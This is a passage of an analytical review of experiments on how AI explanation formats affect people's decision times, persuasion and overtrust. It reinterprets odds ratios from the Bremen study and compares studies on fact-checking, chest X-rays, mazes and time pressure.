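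These measures also have weaknesses. People may open a document without reading it, and they may not remember accurately what they based a decision on. Warren and colleagues asked participants what they had based their decision on after every claim, which may have encouraged them to use more of the material. The number of clicks also depends on how easy clicking is. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, but in earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10–28% clicked. In the tutoring study, nine of the 16 students who had to click a button to see an explanation never did so, and three of the nine said they had not noticed the button.

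Any measure that participants notice can change how they read, but researchers can test for this with the ordinary time log. They could time everyone and randomly choose half the participants for eye tracking or comprehension questions. If a typical decision with a text explanation took 20 seconds in the measured half and 11 in the other, the measurement would have slowed people down. If the times were about the same, it would be more reasonable to assume that both halves read in much the same way.

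## Are people who see slower formats more likely to change their minds?

In the Bremen experiment, the two slowest formats, bar charts and texts, also made people most likely to switch when the AI disagreed with them. For someone without AI experience, either format roughly doubled the chance of switching. The extra time does not seem to be the reason, because both formats still had large effects after the statistical model accounted for how long people took.

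### From odds ratios to probabilities

Spillner and colleagues fitted a second model to the cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first choice. People switched in 42.9% of these cases. The model is a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 36 people in 100 switch, the odds are 36/64, or about 0.56. The model uses mostly the same predictors as the timing model, plus the time people took to make their final choice.

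An odds ratio is the factor by which a format multiplies the odds of a switch, compared with no explanation:

| Format | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1 | | 36% |
| Highlights | 1.46 | 0.63–3.36 | 46% |
| Bar chart | 4.94 | 1.18–20.7 | 74% |
| Text | 6.54 | 1.97–21.7 | 79% |

The last column starts from the model's intercept, which gives odds of 0.574, or a probability of 0.574 / 1.574 = 36%. A text multiplies the odds by 6.54, to 3.75, which raises the probability to 3.75 / 4.75 = 79%.

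Spillner and colleagues write that people were 4.9 times "as likely" to switch with a bar chart and 6.5 times with a text. These figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities, since 6.5 times a 36% chance would be more than 200%. The probability of switching was about 2.0 times as high with a bar chart and 2.2 times as high with a text.

The percentages apply to a typical person with no AI experience and moderate knowledge of the subject. They depend, like the timing model's predictions, on whether the team subtracted the average from the logarithms of the times. If it did not, someone who spent 10 seconds on the first choice and 7 on the final one would have a 32% chance of switching without an explanation, 70% with a bar chart and 75% with a text explanation, assuming natural logarithms and negligible interactions. The doubling therefore doesn't depend much on whether the team subtracted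 the average.

The published interval for the intercept is clearly a mistake, because it runs from 3.16 to 5.27 and the estimate is 0.574. Its geometric mean is about 4.1, close to the intercept of the timing model, so the team may have copied it from there. Without the correct interval, we can't tell how precise the 36% baseline is. A text explanation would raise a true baseline of 25% to 69%, and one of 50% to 87%.

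Participants' choices support the model's estimate for text. Among those without AI experience who saw texts, 73% switched when the AI was wrong and 77% when it was right, slightly below the estimated 79%.

The odds ratios are very imprecise. With the baseline fixed at 36%, the interval for text corresponds to a switch probability between 53% and 93%, and the one for bar charts to between 40% and 92%. Such wide intervals are unsurprising if only about fifteen people per format had no AI experience, as the published rates suggest. The data are not enough to show whether text or bar charts are more persuasive, or whether highlights have any effect. A rough calculation like the one for the time multipliers gives odds of a switch with text that are 4.5 times those with highlights, with an interval from just over 1 to about 19.

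The AI changed between the two rounds, which could affect this comparison more than it affected the comparison of times. Only people in the second round saw texts or bar charts, and the AI in that round may have been wrong about different students. If its mistakes were more plausible, people would have switched more often whatever the format. The statistical model adjusts for each case, but that can't correct for this difference, because it treats a student as the same case even if the two AIs gave opposite advice.

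### Does the extra time persuade people?

Spillner and colleagues point out that the formats people spent longest on were also the most convincing. If the time itself changed people's minds, those who took longer should have switched more often than others who saw the same format. The formats should also have lost much of their effect once the model controlled for time.

The time people spent on their final decision was not a statistically significant predictor of whether they changed their minds (odds ratio 1.13, 95% interval 0.97–1.32). The odds ratios for bar charts (4.94) and text (6.54) are adjusted for that time.

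Even if the 1.13 is accurate, time accounts for little of the effect. A text makes people take about four times as long, which would multiply the odds of a switch by 1.2 with natural logarithms or 1.3 with base-2 logarithms. That would raise the chance of a switch from 36% to 40% or 42%, far short of 79%. The chance would reach 50% at the top of the interval with base-2 logarithms.

This is good evidence that longer times alone don't explain the switches, but people may still have switched because of what they read. Someone with a text may have taken in its main reasons, while someone without an explanation can only spend the same time on the record and her own thoughts. Since their times are the same, any difference in switching between them appears in the model as an effect of the format.

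Distractions also push the odds ratio for time towards 1. Careful reading may lead one person to accept a text and another to find a weak argument in it and keep her first choice. Both take a long time but only one switches, so time could have no overall effect even if reading influenced both decisions.

The longer people took over their *first* choice, however, the less often they changed their minds, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.70–0.97). Spillner and colleagues describe this as an 18% drop with each doubling of the time, which again refers to odds and assumes base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the drop is 13%. A first choice that took ten times as long would lower the chance of a switch from 36% to between 23% and 27%, depending on the logarithm.

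Spillner and colleagues think people become attached to a choice they have considered in detail. But they also suggest that people who take longer over the first choice are less sure of it, and unsure people should be easier to persuade. Slow choosers didn't have better answers to stick to, either. First choices that took more than 20 seconds were correct 64.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for those that took less than 2 seconds. Another possible explanation is that some people are both slower and more stubborn than others. The published coefficient can't rule this out.

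### Texts persuaded people with AI experience less

Text had a much weaker effect on participants who said they had experience with AI. The interaction between experience and text has an odds ratio of 0.28 (0.09–0.88), so the effect of text for this group is 6.54 × 0.28, or about 1.8. The model's estimates for the two groups are:

| | No explanation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 36% | 79% |
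| Experience with AI | 31% | 46% |

The observed rates again fit the model. Experienced participants who saw texts switched in 37% of cases when the AI was wrong and in 51% when it was right.

Experience did not significantly weaken the effect of bar charts. Experienced participants, probably about four-fifths of the sample, switched in 53% to 59% of cases with a bar chart. Bar charts therefore seem to have persuaded them more than texts did, even though the timing model's estimate is longer for text. The slowest format may therefore not have been the most persuasive for most participants, although the paper reports no direct test of this.

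Spillner and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of experience. People who know AI may be better at judging explanations, or they may just be more sceptical. Better judgement should mainly reduce switches to wrong advice, while general scepticism should reduce all switches. With texts, experienced participants switched less often than the others, by 36 percentage points when the AI was wrong and 26 points when it was right. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from scepticism, with perhaps some from better judgement.

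But if experienced people distrusted AI in general, they should also have switched less when they saw no explanation. In that condition, the difference was small and not significant (odds ratio 0.80, 0.42–1.50). They may have been sceptical of the texts in particular. ChatGPT wrote the texts and added reasons of its own, and people who use chatbots may have learned that a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation. The experiment did not test this.

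The finding is tentative because the interaction was the only significant one of several, and its interval ends only a little below 1. People also reported their own experience with a yes or no, and experience may be related to other traits, such as age or education.

### Do words persuade more than charts elsewhere?

An experiment on fact-checking also found that people followed the AI more with words than with charts. Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, asked 375 people to each rate the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100. One group worked without AI. The other five got an AI's assessment as text, audio, charts, charts with text, or charts with audio. The text used fewer than 60 words to give the verdict, the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and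 the average credibility of the sources. The audio was a computer voice reading the same words.

A rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale:

| What people got | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

The researchers used only correct AI assessments, so in this experiment a more accurate rating also agrees more with the AI. Ratings were significantly more accurate with text, audio and both combinations than with no AI, but not with charts alone. The direct evidence that text beats charts is weaker. Based on the published percentages, text led by 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 17 points, even if every rating is treated as independent.

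The content may also explain part of the gap. The text opened with the verdict in words, such as "somewhat credible", which named the correct quarter of the scale. The three charts showed the probability, the articles and the source rating, so people had to work out the verdict from the numbers. Because nobody gave a rating before seeing the AI's assessment, the experiment can't show how many people changed their minds.

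Robbemond and colleagues recorded decision times but did not report them. In his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making*, Robbemond (2023) reports that both groups with audio took significantly longer, and attributes this to the length of the recordings. He mentions no such difference between text and charts. The two audio groups also agreed with the AI most, which would fit a link between time and persuasion, but text and audio used the same words, and the 8-point difference in agreement between them could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because listeners can't skim a recording.

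The thesis also found that people who enjoy using technology did not agree with the AI more than others did. Enjoying technology is different from having experience with AI, so this doesn't contradict the Bremen result.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether a format can persuade people without taking longer. In the study, 204 participants answered fifteen puzzles, saw an AI's reasoning for each and could then revise their answer. The reasoning appeared either as structured text or as a graph of short linked statements. Both versions came from the same argument, but the graph showed a statement in full only when the user pointed at it.

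For puzzles in words, the researchers found no difference in time between the formats, but people ended up with the AI's wrong answers 14 percentage points more often with text than with the graph (p = 0.03). With about 50 people per format, the study could have missed a small difference in time, but the result suggests that a format can make people follow the AI more without slowing them down much.

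For visual puzzles, in which people had to complete a pattern of shapes, text was both slower and more persuasive than the graph. People took 36.7 seconds per puzzle with text and 28.2 with the graph, and they rejected correct reasoning 19 percentage points less often with text. Time and persuasion did not go together in the puzzles written in words. Both sets of rates count all final answers, including those that already matched the AI's at the first attempt, so they don't measure how often people changed their minds.

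People also rate text as more persuasive. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared written explanations of why a product review might be fake with highlights on the words that mattered most to the AI, and they found the written versions more persuasive. However, the content also differed, because the texts covered cues that people had said they look for in a review, whereas the highlights marked whatever the model had picked up. Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people do. In the word puzzles from *Graphionale*, participants were more satisfied with text, although it more often led them to accept wrong answers.

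## Does more deliberation lead to better decisions?

More deliberation probably doesn't lead to better decisions by itself. In the Bremen experiment, the slowest final choices were the least accurate, but mainly because people took longest when the AI disagreed with them. In other experiments, people under time pressure relied more on the AI or made slightly worse decisions, while attempts to make people think harder have had mixed results. An explanation seems to help most when people can use it to check the advice, however long they look at it.

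### Why the slowest choices were the least accurate

Spillner and colleagues report how often final choices were correct, grouped by how long they took. The last column below is a rough estimate of what these figures would be if time had no effect and accuracy depended only on whether the AI agreed with the person's first choice.

| Time for the final choice | Correct | Estimate from agreement alone |
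|---|---|---|
| Under 2 s | 75.1% | 78% |
| 2–5 s | 73.3% | 75% |
| 5–20 s | 72.7% | 71% |
| Over 20 s | 66.8% | 66% |

People's accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's advice to 72.3% after it. The team compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the decisions that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The published result (χ² = 91.18 for 3,544 decisions) implies that people corrected about 440 wrong first choices and abandoned about 200 right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, which implies roughly 1,500 disagreements. By this estimate, people ended up with the right answer in about 55% of disagreements and about 85% of the cases where the AI agreed with them.

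People also take roughly half as long when the AI agrees with them. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the AI agreed with the person in about 77% of the choices that took less than 2 seconds and in 37% of those that took more than 20. This difference would produce an estimated decline in accuracy slightly larger than the one observed, so the figures are no evidence that deliberation did any harm.

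Hard cases could have a similar effect, because people may take longer over them and still get them wrong. The first choices show little sign of this, though, because they were about equally accurate however long they took. Either difficulty had little influence on time, or the extra time made up for the difficulty.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak link between time and accuracy. In the study, 100 people tried to identify an AI's goal in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, such as eating dots or surviving. Right and wrong answers took about equally long with three of the four kinds of explanation. Right answers took longer with the fourth, a written description of the AI's next move (p = 0.029), but one such result in four tests could easily be chance.

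People who spent more time in total tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.325, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. The correlation doesn't show that taking longer improved scores, because motivated people may both take longer and do better for other reasons.

### How much did the Bremen explanations help?

Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, and Spillner and colleagues conclude that people must have got useful information from the AI's suggestions and explanations. The suggestions clearly helped, but the published figures don't show that the explanations did, because the rise is measured across all four groups, including the 72 people who saw no explanation. The AI was right about eleven of the fifteen students, so someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 73.3%, slightly more than the participants did.

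Much of the gain did not depend on people judging the advice well. The AI was right in about 61% of the disagreements, so switching at random would usually have improved people's answers. If they had switched in 42.9% of disagreements regardless of who was right, accuracy would have risen by about 4 percentage points. The other 3 points or so came from switching more often when the AI was right.

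That selectiveness could have come from the explanations, the student records, or people's doubts about their own first choices. To find out, the team would have to compare the gain in accuracy between formats, and they do not report that comparison.

They do report how often people switched. The last column below shows overtrust, and undertrust is whatever the middle column leaves of 100%.

| Who, and what they saw | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
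|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all formats | 48% | 34% |
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations led people without AI experience to follow the AI almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were more selective with text, but with bar charts they switched more often to wrong advice than to right. No format produced both low overtrust and low undertrust.

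Such indiscriminate trust does little harm as long as the AI is better than the person. At the Bremen rate of 61 correct suggestions per 100 disagreements, inexperienced people with a text would correct about 18 more answers than they got wrong by switching, and experienced people about 17. If the AI were right in only half of the disagreements, the net gain would be about 2 answers for inexperienced people and 7 for experienced people. An experiment with a fairly accurate AI can therefore make an explanation seem useful when it is merely persuasive.

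The comparisons between formats are descriptive, and the groups are small. If about fifteen people who saw texts had no AI experience, the 73.3% comes from only about 30 decisions. The gap of 3.4 points between their two rates then has a margin of error of about 20 points, even if we treat each decision as independent. The inexperienced group may have been just as selective as the experienced group, whose gap was 14 points.

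The team also tested the overall difference in switch rates, 48% versus 34%, and found it highly significant (χ² = 36.42). This test and the accuracy test treat the decisions as independent, although each person made up to fifteen of them. The paper also gives 3,544 decisions for both tests, although the comparison of switch rates should include only disagreements. Dependence alone probably doesn't overturn either result. Even if the effective number of independent decisions were only a third of the total, the test statistics would be about 12 for switching and 30 for accuracy, still well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

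A more serious limitation is that the AI was wrong about only four of the fifteen students. If its advice about those four happened to look less plausible, people would have switched to it less often even if they were not good at spotting errors in general.

Other experiments also give mixed results on whether explanations help people judge the advice. Chen and colleagues conclude from their study of tutors that explanations can improve performance, particularly among novices. But Marusich and colleagues found that people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

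### When an explanation makes checking easy

A theory from behavioural economics may explain why some formats reduce overtrust and others don't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a right answer. They check when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If reading the explanation is nearly as much work as the task, many people accept the AI's answer.

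The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, sometimes with an explanation. A highlighted explanation drew the AI's route on the maze, and a written one listed the steps, such as "left, up, right." When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

With medium and large mazes, people followed wrong suggestions more often when the route was written out than when it was highlighted. The percentages appear only in a chart, but the coefficient for both sizes is about 1.63. If it is on the log-odds scale, as seems likely, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the written route. People followed wrong suggestions about as often with a written route as with no explanation. Checking a written route means tracing each step on the maze, which is hardly easier than solving it.

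Several further results fit the theory:

- Highlights reduced overtrust, compared with the suggestion alone, only in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided takes the most effort.
- When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.
- People followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent.
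- People gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes than for written ones, when they could choose between a larger payment without an explanation and a smaller one with it.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a check catches every error, checking raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points. That is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher pay rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one, which is too little for most people to bother tracing a long route.

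It is less clear how far the theory applies to the Bremen explanations. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but reading about student 2309 can't prove that he will graduate. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves warn that explanations such as SHAP give only a rough idea of how the AI reached its answer and don't necessarily reveal whether that answer is right. If careful reading rarely shows whether the AI is right, the theory predicts that people will skim, which is what most Bremen participants seem to have done. It also implies that a shorter text would save time but not necessarily improve decisions.

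### Text and image highlights on chest X-rays

Medical images provide a more realistic test. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge whether an AI's finding, such as pneumonia, was present in a chest X-ray. All were trained to read X-rays, but the study was aimed at non-radiologists. Each person judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a text explanation, a saliency map, or both. A saliency map highlights in colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's finding. The AI was right 70% of the time.

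Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, people were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less often than with both. The effect depended on the explanation's content. When the AI's finding was wrong but three radiologists had rated the explanation's content as comparatively accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they saw text than if they saw no explanation.

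The same willingness to agree could help when the AI was right. When a correct finding came with a poor explanation, people were right more often with text than with a saliency map or the two combined.

The times make it hard to credit deliberation for the lower overtrust with combined explanations:

| Explanation | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 s |
| Saliency map | 39.6 s |
| Text | 42.8 s |
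| Text and saliency map | 43.1 s |

People spent almost exactly as long with text alone as with text and saliency maps together, but wrong advice misled them more often with text alone. They spent about 3 seconds less with saliency maps alone than with text alone, and also overtrusted the advice less. The accuracy of an explanation's content had no significant effect on time, but it strongly affected whether people made the right decision. A hospital that monitored only how long its doctors looked at each image would not have detected this effect on their decisions.

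Participants ranked the text version highest on average and saliency maps lowest, but the text version was not the safest format. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate by design.

The participants saw the X-ray and the AI's finding together, so the overtrust and times in this study are not directly comparable with the Bremen figures.

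### What happens when people have less time?

Only an experiment that changes how long people think can test whether the time itself matters. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, come closest to the Bremen set-up. Their 302 participants used a two-step workflow to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice came with no explanation, with highlighted words, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT. The highlights came from LIME, another method for estimating feature importance.

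Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the basic condition, they earned a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer. In the second, they also lost 80 cents for every wrong one. In the third, they earned the bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds.

The time limit reduced accuracy slightly, and the type of pressure was a significant predictor of accuracy in the researchers' model. Under the time limit, people given either kind of explanation also corrected fewer of their own mistakes after good advice and resisted bad advice less often. Those two changes are less certain, because pressure was not a significant predictor of either.

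People normally took about 30 seconds per review, but under the 30-second limit they finished in 20 seconds on average. Haduong and Smith think anxiety made them rush, and one participant admitted to going along with the AI whenever the timer was running. The loss in accuracy could therefore come from stress as well as from shorter deliberation.

The financial penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first choice and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. It rose slightly when the advice came without an explanation and fell slightly when it came with a text explanation. With text explanations, the penalty also made people somewhat worse at resisting wrong advice.

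This is only weak evidence against deliberation. Ten percent more time adds just one second to a 10-second decision, and the task gives people little to reason about. Unaided, people get about 55% of these reviews right, barely better than chance. ChatGPT could also have written an equally confident explanation for the opposite answer, so even a careful reader could not reliably tell whether the text was right.

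Another study of time pressure, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), looks at pathologists' work. It reports how far 28 people moved towards an AI's estimate, on a scale where higher values mean more reliance. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The same people worked under both conditions, so differences between individuals can't explain the increase. But the average alone doesn't show whether their decisions got worse, because moving towards the AI helps when it is right.

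In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, extra time moved people further from wrong AI predictions. Together with the results for hotel reviews and pathology, this suggests that people rely more on the AI when they are short of time. These results don't show that people who already have enough time would benefit from more.

### Forcing people to engage

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think more carefully instead of just giving them more time. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

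In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations. One was a two-step workflow, and another made people wait before they saw the AI's advice. The forcing designs significantly reduced overtrust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs also made people less likely to accept correct advice. People liked and trusted the most effective designs least.

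They mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Someone who dislikes it can still sit through a delay without thinking about the problem.

All the Bremen participants whose times Spillner and colleagues analysed used a two-step workflow, which is one of these forcing designs. The workflow may have lowered their overtrust and raised their undertrust in every format. The formats could also affect trust differently in a system that shows its advice immediately.

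A more recent experiment found no clear benefit from forced reflection. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people twenty questions about meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. Two of these required them to think about the advice. One group had to state how confident they were and how confident they thought the AI was. Another got reflective questions from the AI about its suggestion.

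Neither confidence ratings nor questions significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.67 and 0.30, respectively). The confidence ratings did increase measured engagement, so people can apparently get more involved in a decision without making a better one. But each group had only 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

People's decisions could have been much better. According to the published counts, they abandoned 46% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected only 42% of their wrong answers after right advice.

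The results for ordinary explanations are contradictory. The paper's summary lists text among the formats that improved accuracy, while its detailed results show an improvement with visual explanations but no significant improvement with text. Any improvement could also come partly from repetition, because participants always saw the extra support on their third attempt at the same question.

A better test would assign people at random to different reading times. Everyone could see the same explanation after making a first choice, and the answer buttons would appear after 5, 20 or 70 seconds. To detect a change in overtrust from 35% to 45%, researchers would need about 370 decisions per condition in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Each person in the Bremen experiment faced only about two such decisions, so the test would take roughly 180 people per condition, or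 more if each person's decisions were strongly related. An AI that made more mistakes would reduce the number of people needed, but participants might notice and stop listening to it.
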